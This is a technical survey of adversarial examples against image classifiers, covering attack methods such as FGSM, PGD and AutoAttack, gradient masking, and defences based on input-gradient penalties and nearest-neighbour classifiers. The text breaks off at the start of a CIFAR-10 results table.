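# Input-gradient penalties and nearest-neighbour classifiers as defences against adversarial examples

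## Adversarial attacks and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In most of this research, the inputs are images and the classifier is a neural network. Interest grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make accurate networks mislabel images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a network labels one of them as a yield sign.

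Researchers have proposed many defences. One family trains a network so that its loss (a measure of its error, which training reduces) changes little when the input changes a little. Another labels an input by looking up the most similar training examples. How well either appears to work depends heavily on who attacks it and how, so this section describes the attacks first.

### What the attacker may change

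An image x is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a change δ. The result x + δ is an adversarial example if it is still a valid image, the classifier labels it wrongly, and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

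Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to 4, about 1.6 per cent of the range. This is the usual budget for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) uses it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 8/255 is common. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, researchers often allow 0.3, or 30 per cent of the range. Such a large change matters less in these images because they consist almost entirely of ink and blank paper.

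The two norms permit different attacks. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and moving each by 4/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 could move every value by about 2/255, or switch nine values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. A defence built for one norm may do little against attacks under the other.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model's score is a weighted sum w·x of the input values. Suppose an attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The ℓ∞ size of the change is ε however many values there are, but its effect on the score grows with n, and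 images have many values. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

Norm budgets are a simplification. Someone disguising malware, for example, has no reason to keep the change small as long as the program still does its damage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this way of limiting the attacker "highly limited" but defends it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A model that withstands attacks within the budget may still fail under those conditions.

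### What the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The true figure would be the share it classifies correctly under every possible change within the budget, but finding this for a neural network usually takes too much computation. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where the stated one failed. A certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the prediction, so the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified for the whole budget gives a lower bound.

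A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the defence. A black-box attacker has less access, perhaps only enough to submit inputs and see the labels. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a scale from white-box through grey-box and black-box to "no-box", and explains that white-box testing became the most common kind because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. Security engineers have an older reason for assuming a white-box attacker, Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that one should never rely on a system's design staying secret.

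In a transfer attack, an attacker builds adversarial examples against one model and uses them on another. Papernot and colleagues developed this into a method for an attacker who can only query the target. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the labels, trains a substitute network on those pairs, and attacks the substitute, whose gradients are available. The resulting examples often work on the target too because the two models have similar boundaries between classes.

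An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it is meant to defeat. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, since a researcher may have every parameter of a model and still run a stock attack with default settings. Carlini and colleagues regard such a test as having very limited value, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences. They ask anyone proposing a defence to work out why the usual attacks might fail on it, and then to build an attack that avoids those problems.

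### Following the gradient

Most white-box attacks use the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. Each entry gives the direction in which to nudge that value to make the loss rise, and how fast it rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, keeps only the directions and spends the whole budget in one step:

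x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

θ denotes the network's parameters, y the correct label and L the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget could raise it further. Real losses are nonlinear, so the best direction at x may be poor a short distance away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient at each:

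xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. Attackers often run PGD several times from random starting points inside the region, in case one run gets stuck.

PGD is also the engine of adversarial training, the usual baseline for robustness. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

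min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that most increases the loss on this example. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, attacks them with a few steps of PGD against the current network, updates the parameters on the attacked images, and repeats. If the inner search were perfect, a small enough loss would guarantee that no permitted attack works, but PGD only approximates that search. It is also slow, because every attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Other defences are appealing largely because they avoid this extra computation. Even so, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*,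 still count adversarial training among the most effective defences.

### AutoAttack

PGD has settings, and a poor choice of settings makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user, and called it AutoAttack:

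- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. It maximises the cross-entropy, the standard training loss.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss (explained below), aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB also uses gradients, but it looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, where PGD looks for the highest loss inside the budget.
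- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that move the class scores the right way.

The change of loss in APGD-DLR repairs a specific fault. A network computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities; cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Anyone can bring this about by multiplying all the scores by a large constant. Every label stays the same and the model is exactly as vulnerable as before, yet PGD has nothing left to follow. The "difference of logits ratio" removes the effect by dividing one gap between scores by another:

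DLR = −(score of correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Using different kinds of attack matters because a model can resist one kind of search but not another. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, which is appropriate because its attacks are fixed and not adapted to any particular defence. It remains the standard test in the field, and Yu and colleagues use it for all their robust accuracy figures.

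### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions, so attacks that follow them fail. Adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget, and an attacker can find them by other means.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes masking more geometrically, as a gradient at the input that does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Masking can be an accident of training or follow directly from a defence's design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call the second case obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They list several symptoms: one-step attacks do better than many-step ones, black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack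 missed, or attacks with no limit on perturbation size sometimes fail when they should always succeed.

### A flat loss

Gradient-penalty defences add a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the input gradient. If the gradient at an example is small, a small step in any direction changes the loss only slightly, so the network should be hard to fool. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues treat a small gradient as a necessary condition for robustness.

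A small input gradient may not be enough to make a model robust. The gradient describes the loss at a single point, but an attacker can change every input value by up to 4/255 at once, and a loss that is flat at the training image can rise steeply just beyond it. Papernot and colleagues raised this objection early, arguing that defences which make a model robust only in a tiny neighbourhood of the training data also shrink the gradients that attackers use, and so mask gradients. The penalty might therefore flatten the loss across the whole attack budget, or only at the point where FGSM computes its gradient. We would expect FGSM to have a low success rate in either case.

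### Relying on stored examples

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier trains only by storing the labelled examples. Given a new input, it computes the distance to each one, picks the k closest, and returns the most common label among them. If k is 5 and the five stored digits closest to a new image are three 3s and two 8s, the classifier returns 3. To change that answer, an attacker has to alter the image enough to change which five are nearest, for instance by bringing a third 8 into the group in place of a 3.

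Nearest-neighbour classifiers might resist attack because an attacker must move the input far enough to change its nearest neighbours. Take k = 1, and suppose that the closest training example with the right label is at distance a from the input and the closest with any other label is at a greater distance b. Moving the input by some length changes its distance to any training example by at most that length, so no change shorter than (b − a)/2 can alter the label. With a = 4 and b = 10, the attacker must move the input at least 3 units. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) states that a one-neighbour classifier is robust when examples with different labels lie far apart and new inputs fall close to the training data. Real datasets often break the first condition, since most contain some nearby pairs with different labels.

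*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) summarises a further argument from Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and many researchers suspect that adversarial changes push an input off that sheet. The region of inputs closest to each stored example extends outward from the sheet, so under certain assumptions an input pushed straight off the sheet keeps the same nearest neighbour.

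The kNN vote also has no useful gradient. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) explains that each possible set of k neighbours corresponds to a region of input space bounded by flat faces. The neighbours, and hence the label, are constant inside a region, and the output jumps at the borders. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) describe the same behaviour in terms of a single stored example, which gets a full vote if it lies within the distance of the k-th neighbour and none otherwise. Because the derivative is zero inside a region, FGSM applied directly would return the original image.

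This is a pure case of gradient masking, and Papernot and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier as their example when they introduced the term. An attacker can get round it by replacing the hard choice of neighbours with a soft one. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) does this by giving every stored example z a vote with weight proportional to e^(−‖z − x‖²), so that near examples count for a lot and distant ones for almost nothing. The smoothed classifier has a gradient everywhere, so the attacker can run FGSM against it and submit the result to the original classifier. This is easy with white-box access, because the attacker then has the training set, which plays the same role in a kNN classifier as weights do in a network.

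Both kinds of defence can defeat a standard gradient attack without being robust, and weak tests have often made other defences look more robust than they were. Each method therefore needs testing against attacks designed specifically to defeat it, to see whether its gain holds.

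## The input-gradient penalty on small image classifiers

The penalty on input gradients dates from the early 1990s, about twenty years before Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in neural networks. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun used it to improve generalisation, meaning a network's accuracy on examples it did not train on. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), they argued that small changes in the input should not change the output, and added a term to the training loss to discourage them from doing so. The term is a function of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. The method is called double backpropagation because it runs backpropagation, the usual layer-by-layer calculation of derivatives, a second time. They had already reported in *Improving generalization performance in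 character recognition* (1991) that it helped networks to read characters.

Interest in the penalty returned once adversarial examples became a research topic. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), several researchers proposed such a penalty but had trouble computing the derivatives it requires, and settled for approximations such as penalising each layer separately. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived a family of gradient penalties from the attacker's problem. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, then tested double backpropagation itself as a defence, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

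### The objective and one training step

Ross and Doshi-Velez choose the parameters θ that minimise the sum, over all training examples, of

L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)‖₂²

L is the cross-entropy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the squared ℓ2 length of the input gradient. Drucker and Le Cun used squared error instead of cross-entropy.

One training step goes as follows:

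1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute the loss.
2. Run backpropagation all the way to the pixels, which gives the input gradient g for each image.
3. Square the entries of g, add them up, multiply by λ, and add the result to the loss.
4. Differentiate this total with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The last step needs second derivatives. The input gradient is already a derivative of the loss, and to shrink it the training program must know how each weight affects it. The derivative of ‖g‖₂² with respect to the weights is

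2 · (∂g/∂θ)ᵀ g

The matrix ∂g/∂θ contains one second derivative of the loss for each pair of a pixel and a weight. For a network with a million weights and MNIST's 784 pixels, that is 784 million numbers per image. Training requires only the product of this matrix with g, which a second backpropagation through the operations of the first can compute without constructing the matrix.

In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with one-step attacks roughly tripled it. The penalised networks also seemed to need more steps to converge. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reduces the extra computation by replacing the second backpropagation with a finite difference.

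### From the attacker's budget to the penalty

Drucker and Le Cun had no attacker in mind, but the penalty follows quite directly from the attacker's problem. Suppose the attacker may add any change δ of size at most ε. For small changes the loss is close to a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

The attacker therefore wants the permitted δ with the largest g·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each value can move by ε independently of the others, so the best choice is the FGSM step. It raises the loss by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along g itself and raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. In general, an attacker with an ℓp budget can raise the loss by about

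ε · ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and ‖·‖_q is called the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. Lyu and colleagues put this term into the training objective. By this reasoning a defender who expects ℓ∞ attacks should penalise the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez used is a better match for ℓ2 attacks, although FGSM, their main attack, has an ℓ∞ budget.

For example, a model with two inputs could compute the score w·x with w = (3, −4) and predict +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y·w·x)), where y is the correct label. For an input with score 1 and correct label +1, the loss is 0.313 and the input gradient is −0.269 times w, or (−0.807, 1.076). The gradient's ℓ1 norm is 1.88, so with ε = 0.1, the first-order estimate of the largest increase in the loss is 0.1 × 1.88 = 0.188.

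The attacker's best move is to subtract 0.1 from the first input and add 0.1 to the second. This lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, from 1 to 0.3. The loss at a score of 0.3 is 0.554, so the true rise is 0.241, more than a quarter above the estimate. The estimate is too low because it uses only the gradient at the starting point, and the loss gets steeper as the score falls.

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) uses the same approximation to estimate the smallest change that causes an error. The estimate is the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss at which the model makes a mistake, divided by the dual norm of the gradient. In the two-input example, a mistake begins at a loss of log 2, or 0.693, so the estimate is (0.693 − 0.313)/1.88 = 0.20. But a change of 0.143 to each input is enough to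 bring the score to zero, so the first-order estimate overstates the safe distance by about 40 per cent.

The error can be far larger for a confident model. Multiplying both weights by 10 gives w = (30, −40) and a score of 10. As with the rescaled scores that stall PGD, the predictions and the smallest successful attack stay the same. But the loss at this input is now almost zero, and the ℓ1 norm of its gradient falls from 1.88 to about 0.003. The first-order estimate of the rise in loss for ε = 0.1 becomes 0.0003, while the true rise is about 0.049, roughly 150 times as large. A penalty on the loss gradient can therefore fall because the model has become more confident, with no gain in robustness. In practice, training applies the penalty across many examples, including ones the network gets wrong, where large weights increase the loss.

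### One-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The same approximation connects the penalty to adversarial training. Suppose that a trainer attacks each image with one gradient step and averages the loss before and after the attack. The average is

½ [L(x) + L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖g‖_q

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this to show that, for small ε, training on one-step attacks amounts to a gradient penalty of weight ε/2. Training on FGSM examples approximates an ℓ1 penalty, and training on the corresponding ℓ2 attacks approximates double backpropagation without squaring the gradient's norm.

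Adversarial training achieves this without second derivatives by computing the weight gradient at a second point, the attacked image. The difference between the weight gradients at the two points gives approximately the same information as the second derivatives would about how the weights affect the input gradient. This equivalence holds only while the loss is close to linear between the two points. There is no reason to expect that at an MNIST budget of 0.3, so the two methods may produce quite different networks.

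Lyu and colleagues also trained networks this way, by computing the worst first-order change to each image and minimising the loss on the changed image. They used the ℓ2 version on Maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The error rate on clean MNIST images fell from 0.94 to 0.78 per cent. On images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 added to each pixel, it fell from 2.42 to 1.29 per cent, and for a convolutional version from 20.17 to 14.36 per cent.

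The experiments included no adversarial attack, and random noise is a much easier test. Under noise, the effects of the pixel changes on the loss mostly cancel, while an attacker chooses the sign of each change so that the effects add up. If all 784 entries of an MNIST gradient had the same size, an attack that moved each pixel by 0.1 would raise the loss, to first order, 28 times (the square root of 784) as much as a typical draw of noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Resistance to noise is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works as a defence.

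### Gradients grow with image size

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an attacker's effect on a linear model grows in proportion to the number of input values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this ignores how people choose a network's starting weights. These weights usually have a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals at a stable size from layer to layer. With d inputs, a typical weight is therefore about 1/√d in size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient adds up d terms of that size, which gives √d, so the damage from an ℓ∞ attack grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

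They prove this for freshly initialised fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They find that the rest of the architecture hardly matters. A 224 by 224 colour image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit. By this rule, a fresh network for the larger images would have a gradient about 14 times as large in ℓ1 norm, and the same change per pixel would have about 14 times the effect.

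Training could in principle undo this growth. To test this, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained networks of nearly the same structure at each size. After training, the gradient norm and vulnerability to PGD still grew with √d, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall.

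They also found that, as training progressed, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. This is a concern for any penalty of this kind, because the penalty acts only at the training images, while an attacker at test time starts from different ones.

### The tests by Ross and Doshi-Velez

Ross and Doshi-Velez used three datasets of small images: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers, which they converted to greyscale) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). On each dataset they trained four versions of the same small network, which had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. One version had no defence, one had the gradient penalty, and one used adversarial training with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The fourth used defensive distillation, which trains a network a second time on softened class probabilities from the first round.

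They measured accuracy under two one-step attacks, FGSM and a targeted version they call TGSM. TGSM changes the input to reduce the loss for a chosen label, usually the next digit up. They generated adversarial examples against each of the four networks and tested every network on all of them. Testing a network on its own examples gave a white-box result, and testing it on another network's examples gave a transfer result.

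The penalised network did very well on transferred examples. At budgets up to 0.3, the adversarially trained network sometimes did slightly better, as one might expect since it had trained at that budget. At larger budgets, the penalised network generally did better on all three datasets. The results for TGSM were similar.

White-box results were much weaker. Examples built against the penalised network fooled it, and they fooled the other three networks equally well. Ross and Doshi-Velez thought such examples might be useful to attackers because they might transfer unusually well. This also makes the transfer results weaker evidence for the defence, because an attacker who suspects the defence can train a penalised substitute and build examples against it.

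The distilled network shows why both kinds of test are useful. Its FGSM gradients were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which left the images unchanged, so the network classified them well. On examples built against other networks, it did no better than the undefended network and often did worse. The penalised network's gradients were small but did not vanish, and they varied much less from image to image. It was vulnerable to examples built against it, which suggests that the attack had a usable gradient to follow.

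On SVHN, Ross and Doshi-Velez also combined the penalty with adversarial training. The combination had the best accuracy of any version against white-box FGSM and against examples transferred from undefended networks. Like every other version, it still failed on examples transferred from penalised networks. Among the MNIST examples built against the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.4, those that fooled that network were largely different from those that fooled the penalised one, so the two defences seem to work differently.

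### What people saw in the altered digits

Accuracy can be misleading for some attacks. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the Jacobian to find the pixels that would most raise the score of a target class and lower the others. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe it as changing one pixel at a time and checking the effect, until the network predicts the target or the attack reaches its limit on altered pixels. If the attack has to change a 3 until it really looks like an 8, a network that classifies it as an 8 has hardly made a mistake, but the accuracy figure still counts it as an error.

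Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that many JSMA examples against the penalised network looked like their targets, and ran a pilot study with 11 people to check. Each person saw 30 images, made by altering ten digits once against each of three networks (undefended, distilled and penalised). The images were either MNIST digits altered by JSMA or SVHN digits altered by a many-step version of TGSM, and each had fooled the network it was made to attack. Without knowing the original digit, people gave the most plausible and second most plausible labels for each image, or marked it as unrecognisable.

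| Share of examples | Undefended | Distilled | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: people read the target | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: people read the target | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

On MNIST, people read 16.4 per cent of the penalised network's adversarial examples as the digit the attacker was aiming for, compared with 2.0 per cent for the undefended network. Participants described many of the penalised network's images as fairly convincing, and some of the others as digits with noise added.

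These percentages are based on few judgements. Eleven people judged 30 images each, which gives 330 judgements, or about 55 for each network on each dataset, so the 2.0 per cent is probably a single image and the 16.4 per cent about nine. For the difference in unreasonable mistakes between the undefended and penalised networks, Ross and Doshi-Velez give p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The definition of "reasonable" is also generous, since it includes images that people could not recognise as any digit, so an attack that made a digit unrecognisable would count in the network's favour.

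The study used a slightly different penalty, on the gradient of the cross-entropy between the predictions and a uniform distribution over the classes, and its networks were trained for only four passes through the data. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so we can't tell from the study whether convincing adversarial examples are specific to the penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez say that a larger study including adversarial training would be necessary. I read the result as suggestive on MNIST and weak on SVHN, where the undefended network's examples already fooled people 40 per cent of the time.

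### Stronger attacks on the plain penalty

All of Ross and Doshi-Velez's accuracy figures come from one-step attacks. They used many-step attacks only to make images for people to look at, so their results don't show how many images the penalised network would still classify correctly against an attacker who took many small steps within a fixed budget. They also chose λ by accuracy against transferred FGSM examples, among settings that kept at least 97 per cent of normal accuracy, which favours the kind of test on which the penalty then did best.

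In *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) tried the ℓ1 penalty, which is the one that follows from the dual-norm argument for ℓ∞ attacks. They penalised the gradient of each class output instead of the gradient of the loss, partly because a penalty on the loss gradient fades as the network's errors shrink. In the two-input example above, the gradient of the score is w, however confident the model is.

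Seck and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST and attacked them with white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3. As the penalty weight λ rose from 0.1 to 50, accuracy under attack about doubled in each network, from 22.6 to 45.1 per cent in one, from 3.2 to 6.4 in another and from 13.7 to 29.9 in the third. Clean accuracy stayed around 99 per cent. These robust accuracies are poor for a single-step attack, and a many-step attack should lower them further. Seck and colleagues conclude that the penalty has an effect but is not enough on its own. When they added it to FGSM training, accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 rose from 95.7 to 97.6 per cent in one network and from 95.5 to 96.6 in another, but fell from 98.7 to 97.8 in the third. They ran no many-step attack on any of these networks.

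Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did use PGD, on CIFAR-10, and their results are the most favourable to the penalty. Networks with ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties reached about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained on one-step attacks or on PGD. The choice of norm made almost no difference, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient rose and fell together in every network they trained. However, their attack could change each value by only 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, and a first-order argument should work best for changes this small.

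The results are different at about three times that budget. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with various defences and attacked it at 4/255. The defences included the penalty, adversarial training, strong weight decay, which discourages large weights, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

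| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.65% | 21.90% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Strong weight decay | 91.52% | 47.83% | 1.85% | 0.63% |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34% | 31.50% | 7.50% | 2.25% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75% | 24.93% | 12.80% | 12.79% |
| Adversarial training | 82.67% | 67.62% | 65.58% | 64.82% |

The last column comes from attacks that Lee and Chandrakasan modified to correct three faults that make PGD fail for superficial reasons. When the loss is too close to zero to give a usable gradient, they aim the attack at the second most likely class. They replace ReLU and max pooling with smooth functions when computing gradients, because a small change to the input can switch units on or off. When an attack needs more steps than usual, they start it in a direction where the gradient changes quickly.

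These corrections removed most of the apparent robustness of spectral normalisation and weight decay but barely reduced the penalty's. The penalty's 12.8 per cent therefore does not seem to come from these forms of gradient masking. It is a real gain over an undefended network, which PGD defeats almost completely, but only about a fifth of what adversarial training achieves. Under FGSM alone, weight decay would have wrongly appeared far more robust than the penalty.

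The comparison is not entirely even, because the adversarially trained network had trained on attacks at 8/255, twice the test budget, and lost nine points of clean accuracy, while the penalised network lost about two. A larger λ might have made the penalised network more robust and lowered its clean accuracy further, but the table has only one setting of the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later obtained much stronger results with a gradient penalty on ImageNet, using a different kind of network.

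## Finite differences and random projections as cheaper penalties

Ordinary training stores the output of every layer during the forward pass and uses those values once, in the backward pass. Double backpropagation also differentiates the backward pass, so it must store that pass's intermediate results and then work back through both passes. The extra memory and time are tolerable for a small MNIST network but grow with network depth and image size. Chris Finlay and Adam Oberman, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), considered the method impractical for large networks.

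That was probably too pessimistic. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used double backpropagation on ImageNet. It took 1.85 seconds per batch on eight GPUs, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training and 2.94 for adversarial training with three PGD steps. By then, researchers had developed two kinds of penalty that needed less computation. One replaces the second derivative with a difference between two losses, and the other uses a random projection to estimate the size of the whole Jacobian.

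### A difference between two losses

Finlay and Oberman estimate the squared length of the input gradient g by moving the image a short distance h along the gradient and measuring how much the loss rises:

‖g‖₂² ≈ [ (L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h ]², where d = g / ‖g‖₂

One training step goes as follows:

1. Run backpropagation to the pixels to get g, and rescale it to length 1 to get d.
2. Treat d as a constant from here on, and make a second image x + h·d.
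3. Compute the loss on both images, form the estimate above, multiply it by λ and add it to the loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights by ordinary backpropagation.

Treating d as a constant is harmless because the length of g equals g·d, and a small change in the unit vector d is perpendicular to d, so that change leaves g·d the same to first order. The difference between the weight gradients at the two images then replaces second derivatives, as in one-step adversarial training.

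In the two-input example from the previous section, the gradient has length 1.345. Moving 0.01 along it raises the loss from 0.3133 to 0.3270, which gives an estimated length of 1.369. The estimate is about 2 per cent too high because the loss gets steeper over the step. Penalising the estimate therefore also discourages curvature a little, which Finlay and Oberman count as an advantage over computing the gradient norm exactly.

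The effect on curvature may be slight, though, because the step is short. For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual-norm argument leads to an ℓ1 penalty, and Finlay and Oberman set d to sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so with their h of 0.01 each value moves by 0.00018. An attacker limited to 8/255 can move each value about 170 times as far.

They square the norm because they assume that the attacker incurs a penalty of ‖v‖²/(2δ) for a change v, instead of facing the usual hard limit on its size. A larger δ makes the penalty smaller. To first order, the attacker's maximum net gain is (δ/2)·‖g‖_q², where ‖·‖_q is again the dual norm. They argue that a hard limit can miss an adversarial example just outside it.

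### Bounds for a single image

Finlay and Oberman also derived a test for whether a particular image is safe. It uses a different loss, ℓ(x), which is the highest probability given to any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. This loss is negative when the network classifies the image correctly and zero or positive when the network makes a mistake.

To allow for what happens away from x, they add the modulus of continuity, the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its straight-line estimate:

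ω(ε) = max over all x and all ‖v‖ ≤ ε of [ ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − v·∇ℓ(x) ]

No change of size ε or less can then cause a mistake if

ℓ(x) + ε·‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q + ω(ε) < 0

The three terms require a confident correct answer, a small gradient, and a loss that stays close to its linear estimate. Confidence matters because a network can shrink its gradients by giving every class nearly the same probability, and then a small rise in ℓ is enough to cause a mistake.

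One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with a strong ℓ2 penalty, had an average gradient length of 0.35 and an estimated ω(0.5) of 0.02. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and the next class 0.2, then ℓ is −0.5. With a gradient of average length, the left-hand side is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.02 = −0.305, so no ℓ2 change of length 0.5 should fool the network. For the undefended network, they estimated ω(0.5) at 1.80. Since ℓ cannot be lower than −1, the left-hand side is always positive and no image can pass the test.

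The inequality is a theorem, but it requires knowing ω, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of any substantial size. Finlay and Oberman estimate ω by sampling images and changes to them, recording the largest errors, and fitting an extreme-value distribution to those errors. They acknowledge that the result is a heuristic, not a certificate, and it sometimes fails. For their most robust penalised network under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the test gave an upper bound of 55.3 per cent on the error rate, but attacks on a sample of 1,000 images produced an error rate of 58.7 per cent.

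### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 random images from each dataset with four methods: PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack (which searches for a small change that produces a mistake), the Boundary attack (which uses no gradients) and LogBarrier (which they describe as non-local). For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example that any method found. These are their CIFAR-10 results under the ℓ∞ norm, restated as accuracies. All the networks used ReLU units, and the adversarial training used seven PGD steps.

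| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Hours |
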